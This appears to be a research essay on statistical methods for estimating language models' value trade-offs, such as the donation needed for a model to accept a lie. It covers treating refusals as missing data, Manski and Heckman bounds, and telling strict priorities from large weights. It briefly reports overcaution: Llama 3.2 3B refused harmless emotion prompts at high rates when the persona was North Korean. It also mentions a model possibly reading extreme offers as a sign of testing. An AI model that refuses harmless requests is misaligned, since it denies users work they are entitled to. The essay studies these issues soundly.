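|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 18% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 85% | 18% | 100% |

### How far dropping refusals moves the price

Suppose the model would pick A with probability p if it always answered. It answers with probability r₁ when it would pick A, and with probability r₀ when it would pick B. Among the answers that researchers see,

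odds of A = (p × r₁) / [(1 − p) × r₀]

Taking logarithms gives

observed log-odds = true log-odds + ln(r₁/r₀)

When r₁ and r₀ are equal, as in the opt-out and hurdle models described earlier, the last term is zero, so dropping refusals is harmless.

Now suppose the model answers 90% of the time when it would pick A (r₁ = 0.9) and 30% of the time when it would pick B (r₀ = 0.3). In 100 trials at the donation where it is equally likely to pick either, it would pick A in 50 and answer 45 of them, and pick B in 50 and answer 15. The recorded answers would then favor A by 75% to 25%, a shift of 1.1 in the log-odds. If the log-odds rise by 1.6 with each tenfold increase in the donation, as they roughly do for the first invented model, the estimated price shifts by 1.1/1.6 = 0.69 powers of ten, or a factor of about five. If A is the lie, a true price of $10,000 would be estimated at about $2,000.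 If the model instead answers more readily when it would stay honest, the estimate would be about $49,000.

A flatter curve makes the error much larger. With a slope of 0.5, the same refusals would change the measured exchange rate by a factor of about 160.

The size of the bias depends on the ratio of r₁ to r₀, so the refusal rate alone is a poor guide to it. If a model refuses 90% of the time whichever way it leans, its refusals cause no bias. A low refusal rate does limit the bias, however. If a model refuses 5% of the time at its even point, then in the worst case every refusal hides the same choice. One answering rate is then 1 and the other 0.9, and at a slope of 1.6 the measured exchange rate is off by about 16%.

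The ratio may also change along the ladder, which distorts the slope. Suppose the amount of money has no effect on a model's preferences, but r₁/r₀ climbs steadily from 1 at $10 to 10 at $1 million. Dropping the model's refusals would add 0.46 to the slope, so its preferences would appear to depend on the size of the donation even though only its refusals do.

### Four treatments of the third model

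These are the third model's acceptance rates under four treatments of its refusals. The last column interpolates between neighbouring offers on a logarithmic scale:

| Treatment of refusals | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | Even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0% | 7% | 30% | 50% | 67% | 100% | $10,000 |
| Counted as turning the offer down | 0% | 5% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 5% | None |
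| Counted as half of each | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 52.5% | 52.5% | $10,000 |
| Left unknown | 0–20% | 5–35% | 15–65% | 15–85% | 10–95% | 5–100% | $300 or more |

Dropping the refusals gives the same price as splitting them evenly, but the agreement means little. With the even split, the curve reaches 50% and then stays almost flat, because nearly all the data at the top offers are refusals that the researchers split. When a curve stays this close to 50% while the offer grows a hundredfold, small changes in method move the crossing a long way. The earlier logit fit to the same split data gave $74,000.

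The last row applies the limits from the previous section, known as Manski's bounds after the economist Charles Manski, to every offer. The upper curve crosses one half at about $300, midway between $100 and $1,000 on a logarithmic scale. The lower curve never reaches one half, so the price has no upper limit.

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) gives a short derivation of these bounds. For a yes-or-no answer, the distance between them equals the refusal rate, and no narrower range is valid without a further assumption. The bounds don't account for sampling error, so with 20 trials per offer the full range of uncertainty is wider.

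An estimate of "$300 or more" is imprecise but still worth reporting, because it rules out a price of $50 and shows that the difference between $10,000 and no price at all comes from how the researchers treat the refusals.

### Selection models and prompt wording

A selection model tries to do better by estimating how refusals and choices are related. The economist James Heckman published the standard version in 1979. For the hospital question, it would have two equations:

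leaning towards the lie = a + b × log₁₀(donation) + e

tendency to answer = c + d × log₁₀(donation) + kz + u

The model answers if the second total is above zero, and then accepts if the first is above zero. The noise terms e and u are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and z affects only whether the model answers. If ρ is zero, the refusals are missing at random. If ρ is positive, the model answers more readily when it is more inclined to lie, so dropping refusals makes it look more willing to lie than it is.

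Without z, the data say very little about ρ. Taking each offer separately, these are the true acceptance rates that would produce the third model's counts:

| Correlation ρ | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | Price of a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47% | 72% | 88% | About $1,300 |
| 0 | 30% | 50% | 67% | $10,000 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 28% | 35% | Above $100,000 |

Every row fits the counts equally well. Only the assumption that the curve is a straight line with normal noise could give a reason to prefer one row over another. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) likewise states that Heckman's model in general can estimate the selection process only because of its distributional assumptions.

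Correlations of this size occur in surveys of people. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs and colleagues, 2026) applied a selection model to an American election survey with response rates of 33% to 38%, and estimated correlations from about zero to about 0.5.

Adding z helps because it gives researchers two measurements of the same preference. Suppose that a second wording of the $10,000 question gets 5 acceptances, 13 rejections and only 2 refusals. Manski's bounds for the acceptance rate are then 25% to 35%, compared with 15% to 85% under the original wording. If the new wording didn't change the preference, the narrower range applies to both. The original refusals must then have mostly replaced rejections, since half of the original answers were acceptances. If the second wording had produced 19 acceptances and 1 refusal, the two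 ranges wouldn't overlap. Unless this was chance, the wording must have changed the preference as well as the refusal rate.

In human surveys, z is often a measure of how hard someone was to reach. Lafférs and colleagues suggest the number of call attempts, and note that such a variable can make the estimates more precise but isn't required. It matters most when few people respond and selection is strong, because the estimates then depend more on the assumed distribution. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) analyses a simulated version of a Norwegian survey, which about half of the 10,000 people invited had answered. It distinguishes people who replied early from those who replied after a reminder.

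With language models, the obvious candidate for z is the wording of the prompt. It can change refusal rates a lot, and researchers can randomize it, but it is hard to find a wording change that affects only refusals. Spelling out who dies greatly changed GPT-4o's exchange rates, so any change to how the outcomes are described is a poor choice for z. Swapping the order of the options can reduce refusals, but it also affects which option the model chooses.

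Changing the instructions around the question seems more promising, for example by telling the model that the survey is hypothetical. Researchers could test this change on trades that the model always answers, such as money for an hour of tedious work. If the model's choices on those trades change, the new instructions fail the test. Passing would be encouraging but not conclusive, since calling a question hypothetical might make a model more willing to lie without making it more willing to do tedious work.

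Chen and colleagues propose using a different sort of variable, one that carries information about the missing answer but is related to whether the answer is missing only through the answer itself. They had language models read customer-service conversations and rate how satisfied each customer seemed, including customers who had left no rating. These ratings narrowed the bounds on average satisfaction by about 89%. For a model with public weights, its internal activations might work as such a variable, since Mazeika and colleagues could predict utilities from them. But activations just before a refusal may also reflect the refusal itself, in which case the method would fail.

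### The same events, different countries

There is good evidence that refusals depend on the content of the question. Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, told four models to take on the identity of someone from one of 110 countries and name the main emotion they would feel during an event. They used the same 7,665 events for every country, with three versions of the instructions. Three of the models almost never refused, but Llama 3.2 3B did so often:

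| Country in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate |
|---|---|
| North Korea | 27.1% |
| Saudi Arabia | 14.8% |
| Iraq | 9.4% |
| Ukraine | 6.3% |
| Germany | 5.2% |

Only the country changed, so it must have caused the differences. For North Korea, the model refused even harmless prompts, such as those about getting into a crowded bus or a father coming home after a long illness. Kamruzzaman and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases, including some as common as "I don't", so the exact rates are uncertain. But a loose search is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference between North Korea and Germany.

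These results rule out answers that are missing completely at random. They don't show whether the refusals are informative, because researchers can record the country and the event but not the emotion the model would have named. This makes comparisons between countries risky. If the model names shame in 20% of its answers for North Korea, the true share over all events, including those it refused, could be anywhere from 15% to 42%. For Germany, the same 20% would give a range of only 19% to 24%.

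A preference study that compares lives in different countries could have the same problem. If a model refused many questions about North Koreans, the exchange rate for their lives would be based only on the questions it answered.

### What researchers do with missing answers

Most studies drop refusals, and some check whether dropping them changes the results. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible actions, and measured how often the models chose the more secular or the more emancipative action. They excluded refusals and unreadable replies, which made up between 1.8% and 2.5% of the data, depending on the language and temperature. They argue that refusals partly reflect regulation and safety policy, which differ between countries, so treating a refusal as a sign of the model's values would confuse those values with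 regulation and policy.

Didenko and colleagues tested how much their decisions mattered by analysing the data in 48 ways, varying the treatment of missing replies, the method of averaging and a few other details. Replacing each missing reply with the model's most common answer to the same scenario changed their measure of agreement between rankings, which runs from 0 to 1, by at most 0.005.

Replacing the missing replies tests only a mild alternative to dropping them, because it assumes that they would have resembled the others. It also doesn't work when a model never answered a scenario, which happened 38 times in the English data, mostly with Alice AI LLM, YandexGPT and YandexGPT-Lite. At 30 attempts each, these cases account for all 1,140 English replies that the replacement left unfilled, out of 2,658 missing. So the check leaves out the cases where the scenario's content is most likely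 to be the reason for the missing replies.

Manski's bounds suggest that the main result would hold anyway. Each of these models missed at most 11 of the 225 scenarios (one a duplicate) in the released file, so its overall score could move by at most about five percentage points. The models' scores span 29 points, so the models at the top and bottom of the ranking would probably stay where they are, though those in the middle might change places.

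Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) got more refusals in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They compared ten models' answers with those of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey, asking each model every question 20 times. Refusals and invalid answers ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare all the models on the same questions, they left out any question that at least one model refused all 20 times.

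The rule removed 8 of 53 questions, mostly about controversial topics or particular institutions. These included the two questions that people most often left unanswered, which were about where they stood between left and right and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment.

Scoring every model on the same questions is fairer than scoring each on the ones it chose to answer, but it means one model's refusals can remove a question for all ten. The scores then measure agreement on less contentious subjects. When the eight questions were left out, GPT-5.5's agreement with the public fell from 0.607 to 0.581 and Claude Opus 4.7's from 0.746 to 0.745, so the gap between them grew by nearly a fifth.

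Wightman and colleagues also resampled the models' replies, including refusals. The differences between social groups were stable, but the scores varied enough that the researchers advise against giving any single score much meaning. However, resampling can't show what the models would have said about the eight missing questions.

Missing answers can also distort an experiment if some conditions produce more of them than others. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), which tests AI recommendations for housing, checks for this in the 3% of its 6,840 main replies that its software couldn't read. *AMEL* (2026) examines whether earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's yes-or-no judgments. About 7% of its 84,088 replies were unreadable, ranging from 6.3% to 9.7% across conditions. One of its checks fills in each unreadable baseline reply with the answer that the earlier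 messages would favour, and each unreadable treatment reply with the opposite answer. Like Manski's bounds, this uses extreme values instead of typical ones.

### Refusing the trade or refusing the question

Contingent valuation surveys have a similar problem. Some people won't pay for a cleaner lake because they don't care about it, while others care a great deal but think the polluter should pay. Economists call the second kind of refusal a protest answer, because the person is rejecting the question.

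To tell protests from genuine zeros, researchers commonly ask people who decline to pay why they declined. "It isn't worth that much to me" counts as a genuine zero, while "The government should pay" or "I don't believe the money would go to the lake" counts as a protest. The sorting takes judgment, since "I pay enough tax already" could be either. Analysts then often drop the protests, and so assume that the protesters value the lake about as much as similar people who answered. This is again the assumption that answers are missing at random, so the follow-up question reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

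AI models can also refuse either a trade or the question about it. A model that replies "no donation could justify a lie" has refused the trade, and its reply contains the same information as turning the offer down. If it instead replies "I can't discuss bribery", it has declined to answer the question, so its preference remains unknown.

Sorting the refusals can narrow the bounds considerably. If the third model was rejecting the trade in 10 of its 14 refusals at $10,000, those 10 count as rejections and only 4 answers are missing. The acceptance rate is then between 15% and 35%, rather than 15% and 85%, so the even point can't be at $10,000. If the model was declining to answer the question in all 14, the follow-up doesn't narrow the bounds.

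### Asking a model that was trained to refuse

A person's stated reason for refusing to pay may be inaccurate, but it usually has some connection to the refusal. The connection could be weaker in a language model, because developers can train it both to decline certain requests and to explain itself in a particular way. "No donation could justify a lie" may be a stock phrase that the model produces after any refusal on the subject. If so, its stated reason would mostly reflect its training examples.

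Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons for refusing predict its choices by following each refusal with a forced choice in the same conversation. A model that refused the trade should nearly always reject it when forced to choose, while a model that refused to answer the question might accept or reject it. If the forced choices are the same whatever reason the model gave, the reasons don't help sort refusals.

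A stronger test would change what happens when the model doesn't answer. The hospital question could include the condition that, if the model doesn't answer, the lie will go out in its name and the hospital will get the money. A model that refuses because it objects to the lie would then have a reason to answer and turn the offer down, so it should refuse to answer less often. A model that follows a trained rule against discussing bribes wouldn't have that reason and should refuse about as often as before. The result could still mislead if the added condition makes the question look more dangerous and triggers the rule more often.

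Treating refusals as missing data assumes that there is a true answer to estimate. Someone who skips a survey question about income still has an income, but a model trained to refuse may have no settled choice behind the refusal. If forced to choose, it would still give an answer, though that answer might depend on the order of the options or on small changes in wording. If the forced answers are stable across such changes, it makes sense to treat the refusals as missing answers and to estimate or bound them. If they aren't, researchers would do better to report how often the model refuses at each donation, without quoting a price for the questions it refused.

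## Can a strict priority be told from a very large weight?

The second invented model turned down all 120 donations. It may put honesty ahead of any sum of money, or it may give honesty so much weight that $1 million is not enough to outweigh it. No finite set of questions can prove which explanation is right, because a weighted sum with extreme enough weights gives the same answers to those questions as a strict priority. But the answers to some questions can make one explanation much less plausible than the other.

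### Weights of 4, 2 and 1

Suppose options differ in three attributes, each either good or bad. A good level is worth 4 points on the first attribute, 2 on the second and 1 on the third. An option that is good only on the first attribute scores 4, while one that is good on both of the others scores 3, so any option that is good on the first attribute outranks any that is bad on it. If two options tie on the first attribute, the one that is better on the second ranks higher, because 2 is more than 1. A chooser who adds up these points therefore ranks the eight possible options exactly as a lexicographic chooser would.

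Jedidi and Kohli worked out when a weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic rule over discrete attributes, and proposed a method for telling the two apart. But if both produce the same ranking, no method can distinguish them using that ranking alone.

One experiment in *Who Gets the Kidney?* used patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. This gave eight profiles and 28 pairs. The researchers compared the choices of 289 people with 30 runs of each model. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 always favoured the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always favoured the one who rarely drank. The researchers say that this behaviour "closely resembles" a lexicographic ordering.

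A strict priority on age would make a model always favour the younger patient, but ordinary weights can easily do the same. The patients differ in age in 16 of the 28 pairs. In nine of those, the younger patient is at least as good on both drinking and health, so choosing the younger one involves no trade-off. The hardest test is a 30-year-old heavy drinker who has had cancer against a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks. A model that adds up points and picks the younger patient there will also do so in the other 15 pairs. If a model works this way, always favouring the younger patient shows only that it gives age more weight than drinking and health combined.

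If each weight is a random number between 0 and 1, one of the three exceeds the sum of the other two half the time, so this result isn't unusual. With six attributes, one weight would exceed the sum of the other five only once in 120 times, so a longer list would have made the result more informative.

People in the study also tended to favour the younger patient, but could choose the older one if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 would produce that choice, and they give the same answers as 4, 2 and 1 on the other 27 pairs. The contrast between flexible people and rigid models may therefore rest on very few comparisons.

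Thirty identical answers don't require an enormous weight either. If the younger patient leads by 4 units of utility in the hardest pair, a logit model predicts a 58% chance that all 30 runs choose that patient. The result still helps predict what the DeepSeek models would do with these eight profiles, but it doesn't show that they would give a kidney to a heavy-drinking 69-year-old rather than a healthy 70-year-old.

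### What 120 rejections are worth

The second invented model has a known bound, "above $1 million", and the question is what else we can infer from its answers. Suppose it does trade, with an even point of $100 million and a slope of 1.6 units of log-odds per tenfold increase. Its log-odds of accepting $1 million are then −3.2, so it has a 96% chance of rejecting each offer of that size. Across all six donation amounts, it would turn down all 120 offers about 37% of the time.

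A chooser with a strict priority that never makes mistakes would turn down every offer. The data therefore favour the strict priority by 1 to 0.37, which is less than 3 to 1. If a strict priority and a very large weight seemed equally likely beforehand, the strict priority would now have a probability of 73%.

This ratio depends on the price used for comparison. It is about 110 to 1 against a price of $10 million but only 1.2 to 1 against a price of $1 billion. To compare a strict priority with trading in general, the researchers need a prior over prices, such as the bell curves used earlier, which were centred on $10,000. If the standard deviation is two powers of ten, the rejections favour a strict priority by about 50 to 1. If it is four, the ratio is 7 to 1, and if it is eight, the ratio is about 3 to 1. The same rejections are therefore much stronger evidence of a strict priority for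 a researcher who thinks very high prices are unlikely.

Adding larger offers to the ladder leaves the same difficulty at higher amounts. Suppose the model also rejected 20 offers at each of $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. A chooser with an even point of $100 billion would still make all those rejections about 37% of the time.

### Travellers who never trade

Economists have looked for signs of strict priorities in surveys where people choose between trips. One approach is to count how many respondents always choose the option that is best on one attribute, called a lexicographic pattern, and compare the count with what a logit model predicts. Someone with an 80% chance of choosing the faster trip in each question will choose it in all eight questions 17% of the time by chance. Rouwendal and Blaeij (2004) made this comparison in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated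 Preference Analysis* and found many more lexicographic patterns than the model predicted.

The excess is evidence against a logit in which everyone has the same preferences, but that model can fail even if nobody has a strict priority. If everyone had a 50% chance of taking the faster trip in each question, only 0.4% would take it in all eight. If half the people had a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance, the average would be the same, but 22% would always take the faster trip and another 22% would never take it. Rouwendal and Blaeij therefore added both classes of lexicographic respondents and differences in preferences to their model.

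Asking people what mattered to them provides separate evidence. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, used three Norwegian internet surveys of car drivers and public transport passengers. Respondents chose between pairs of trips in several sequences of six or nine questions. Depending on the survey and sequence, 21% to 41% always chose the trip that was best on one attribute. The researchers then asked how many attributes had been decisive:

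| Survey | Said only one attribute was decisive, among lexicographic respondents | Among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Car commuters | 36% | 12% |
| Oslo public transport | 10% | 6.5% |
| Tønsberg public transport | 32% | 16% |

Lexicographic respondents were more likely to name a single attribute as decisive, although the differences in Oslo and Tønsberg were significant only at the 10% level. Most of them still said that several attributes had been decisive, which is hard to reconcile with ignoring all but one. Respondents gave these answers after making their choices, so some may be rationalisations.

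The choices support the same conclusion. Among car commuters, 17% to 22% always chose the fastest trip within a given sequence, but only 8.3% did so in all three. Every sequence included travel time, so someone who put speed first should have chosen the fastest trip throughout. In Oslo, 14% to 24% always chose the cheapest trip within a sequence, and 5.8% did so in all three.

Killi and colleagues also found that people with higher incomes were more likely to always choose the fastest trip, as one would expect if people were weighing time against money. They conclude that respondents did this mainly because they had a strong preference and the range of offers was too narrow, though they don't rule out that some were simplifying the task. Like the Dutch travel surveys, this study is better evidence about commuting than about moral commitments.

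### What deleting them does to an exchange rate

Some analysts remove lexicographic respondents before estimating exchange rates. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, tested the effect on four data sets. (They use "non-trading" for always choosing the same alternative, such as the car, and "lexicographic" for the behaviour here.) These are some of their estimates of the value of an hour's travel time:

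| Survey | Respondents removed | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Always cheapest (16%) | 38 kroner | 56 kroner |
| Denmark | Always fastest (6%) | 38 kroner | 28 kroner |
| Denmark | Both groups | 38 kroner | 44 kroner |
| South Yorkshire, car users | Always cheapest (21%) | £4.82 | £9.27 |
| South Yorkshire, bus users | Always cheapest (27%) | £0.96 | £0.83 |
| Australia, first survey, commuters in slow traffic | Always lowest toll (12%) | A$15.09 | A$18.78 |
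| Australia, second survey, commuters in slow traffic | Always lowest toll (41%) | A$14.10 | A$15.48 |

The Danish results are the easiest to interpret, because the trips differed only in time and cost. People who always took the cheapest trip seemed to value their time least, so removing them raised the estimate by 48%. The South Yorkshire figure for car users nearly doubled, but its standard error is so large that it isn't significantly different from zero.

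Removing these respondents makes sense if they weren't trading time against money. If they were trading but had extreme values, removing them discards genuine preferences from one end of the distribution. Hess and colleagues recognise both risks. In the Danish data they lean towards removal, partly because the model fitted better afterwards. That is weak evidence for removal, since a single set of weights will usually describe people more accurately once the most extreme have gone. In the first Australian survey, removing people who always took the lowest toll made the fit worse.

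Keeping these respondents and treating their answers as bounds avoids the choice. Someone who always takes the cheapest trip values an hour at less than the lowest price per hour offered. *The Information Content of a Stated Choice Experiment* uses this reasoning to bound the distribution of values across respondents, and extends the method to allow for mistakes.

### One stray acceptance

So far the danger has been mistaking a large weight for a strict priority. The opposite mistake is also easy. Suppose that the second model accepted one of its 120 offers because of some quirk in how it sampled its reply. A logit fit gives very different prices depending on where that acceptance falls:

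| Donation accepted once | Fitted slope | Estimated price of a lie |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −0.18 | $10⁻²⁴, with acceptance falling as the donation rises |
| $10,000 | 0.18 | $10³¹ |
| $100,000 | 0.64 | $700 billion |
| $1 million | Infinite | $1 million |

The model turned down $1 million in 19 of 20 trials, so the last row is less reasonable than it looks. A strict rule of "never lie" does no better, because unless it allows for mistakes, it gives even one acceptance a probability of zero.

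People often make such mistakes. In the Danish survey, 54% of respondents contradicted themselves at least once, for example by refusing one price to save an hour and accepting a higher price in another question. A test that allowed no errors would reject nearly any rule for most respondents.

The usual remedy is a lapse rate, the probability that the chooser ignores the options and picks at random. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, include one in their model of how three open-weight language models make decisions. With ε for the lapse rate and p for the probability of accepting when the chooser does consider the options, a question with two answers has

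P(accept) = (1 − ε)p + ε/2

In a logit, mistakes become rarer as the gap in utility grows, so a model that strongly prefers honesty should almost never lie for $10. A lapse, however, is equally likely at every donation. Lapses therefore keep the curve between ε/2 and 1 − ε/2, but don't change the donation at which the model is equally likely to lie or be honest.

With a strict priority, p is zero, and one acceptance in 120 implies a lapse rate of about 1.7%. If the acceptance was at $10,000, the best logit curve makes the data only 4% more probable than this explanation does, despite having one more parameter. If it was at $1 million, the best logit curve makes the data about six times as probable, because we would expect a chooser with a price to accept the highest offer first. Another 100 trials at $1 million would help distinguish the two explanations, since a lapse rate of 1.7% would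 produce about one acceptance and a true acceptance rate of 5% would produce about five.

Allowing for lapses is risky because researchers can then dismiss any awkward answer as one. Abels and colleagues use a prior with an average lapse rate of 20% in their fits to games. That may suit games with eleven possible actions, but in the hospital question it would make 12 acceptances out of 120 unremarkable. They also acknowledge that fitting preferences and decision errors together doesn't uniquely separate the two.

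Estimating the lapse rate from other questions is safer. Abels and colleagues repeated 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times, partly for this purpose. The Danish survey included a question in which one trip was better than the other, and its analysts excluded anyone who got it wrong. A language model could similarly be asked to choose between a $1 million donation with no lie attached and no donation at all. If it chose no donation in 3 of 400 trials, its lapse rate would be about 1.5%, and the 120 hospital questions would have a 60% chance of producing at least one stray acceptance.

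This estimate could be too low if lapses are more common on difficult questions. A model may also accept the lie because of its position among the options. If the model accepts it only when the lie is option A, a bias toward that letter is a better explanation than a random lapse.

### Raising the offer

The most direct way to test whether a refusal reflects a strict priority is to offer more. Killi and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that some people who seem unwilling to trade will do so when the compensation increases. They propose giving different groups different ranges of offers. If fewer people refuse to trade in the group with the wider range, at least some of the refusals in the other group happened because the offers were too low.

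Researchers have to widen the range of the attribute that seems to have lower priority while holding the other fixed. In the survey of car commuters, travel time and cost varied by 25% either side of each person's usual trip in the first two sequences, and by 10% in the third. The share who always took the fastest trip barely changed. It was 22% and 19% in the first two sequences and 17% in the third. With a simple weighted sum, shrinking both differences in proportion leaves the price of saving a minute unchanged. For the second invented model, researchers should therefore raise the donation while keeping the lie the same.

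Very large offers are hard to believe. Hess and colleagues warn that excessive incentives make a survey less realistic, which may change the answers. A model might doubt that anyone would give a hospital $100 billion for one lie, or take the offer as a sign that it is being tested. Further rejections could reflect disbelief, and an acceptance might mean only that the model didn't take the question seriously.

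### Offering a small chance of a lie

Researchers can reduce the probability of losing the protected good instead of raising the donation. They might offer $1 million in return for a one-in-two chance that the model has to tell the lie, then lower the chance to one in ten, one in a thousand and so on.

Suppose that a $10 donation is worth almost nothing to the chooser with a price of $100 million. With the slope of 1.6, a $1 million donation adds 8 units of utility and the lie subtracts 11.2. If the chooser weighs outcomes by their probabilities, a 50% chance of the lie subtracts 5.6. The donation then outweighs the risk by 2.4 units, so the chooser accepts 92% of the time. A chooser that puts any reduction in the chance of lying ahead of money would still refuse. The two explanations were hard to separate at $1 million when the lie was certain, but 20 trials with a 50% chance of the lie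 would separate them almost completely.

A refusal would again give only a lower bound on the weight. A model that turns down a $1 million donation that comes with a one-in-a-million chance of having to lie may regard the lie as more than a million times as bad as the donation is good. It may also misjudge small probabilities, or respond to the word "lie" without considering the odds. An acceptance would be ambiguous too, because the model may treat a tiny chance as no chance, or follow a rule that forbids choosing to lie but allows taking a risk of having to lie.

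Changing the question into a gamble could also change the preference. Abels and colleagues found that language models gave roughly equal weight to their own and their partner's money in direct choices without assigned personas, but almost none to their partner's in all three games the study used. One of those games included a stated probability of losing money if the players contributed too little. Researchers should therefore describe the certain lie as a 100% chance, in the same format as the gamble, so that only the probability changes.

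### Making the lie smaller

As the amount of the protected good at stake shrinks, a large weight should have less effect on a model's choice, while a strict priority should have the same effect. The kidney experiment could test this by narrowing the age gap. Suppose that age, drinking and health have weights of 4, 2 and 1, and that each of the 40 years between the patients counts equally, so a year is worth 0.1 points. A model using these weights should choose the healthy older patient over the younger one, who drinks heavily and has had cancer, once the gap falls below 30 years. A model that always puts youth first should keep choosing the younger patient at gaps of 20 years, five years and one year.

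A reversal at one year would be weak evidence against a priority, because the model might follow a lexicographic semiorder, which ignores small differences. A reversal at 20 years would be much harder to explain that way. For the hospital question, the equivalent would be to offer $1 million for misleading one reader about a trivial detail, then make the lie more serious in steps.

A model that refuses even the trivial lie may still not have a strict priority. It could attach a large fixed penalty to any lie, plus a further penalty that depends on the lie. Some travellers may feel this way about toll roads. When Hess and colleagues added a fixed penalty for any toll to their model of the second Australian survey, the value of an hour in slow traffic, measured against tolls, rose from A$14.10 to A$25.11. The results in the first Australian survey were more mixed. Making the lie smaller would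 not remove a fixed penalty for lying, but the model should accept the lie if the donation is large enough or the probability of having to tell the lie is low enough.
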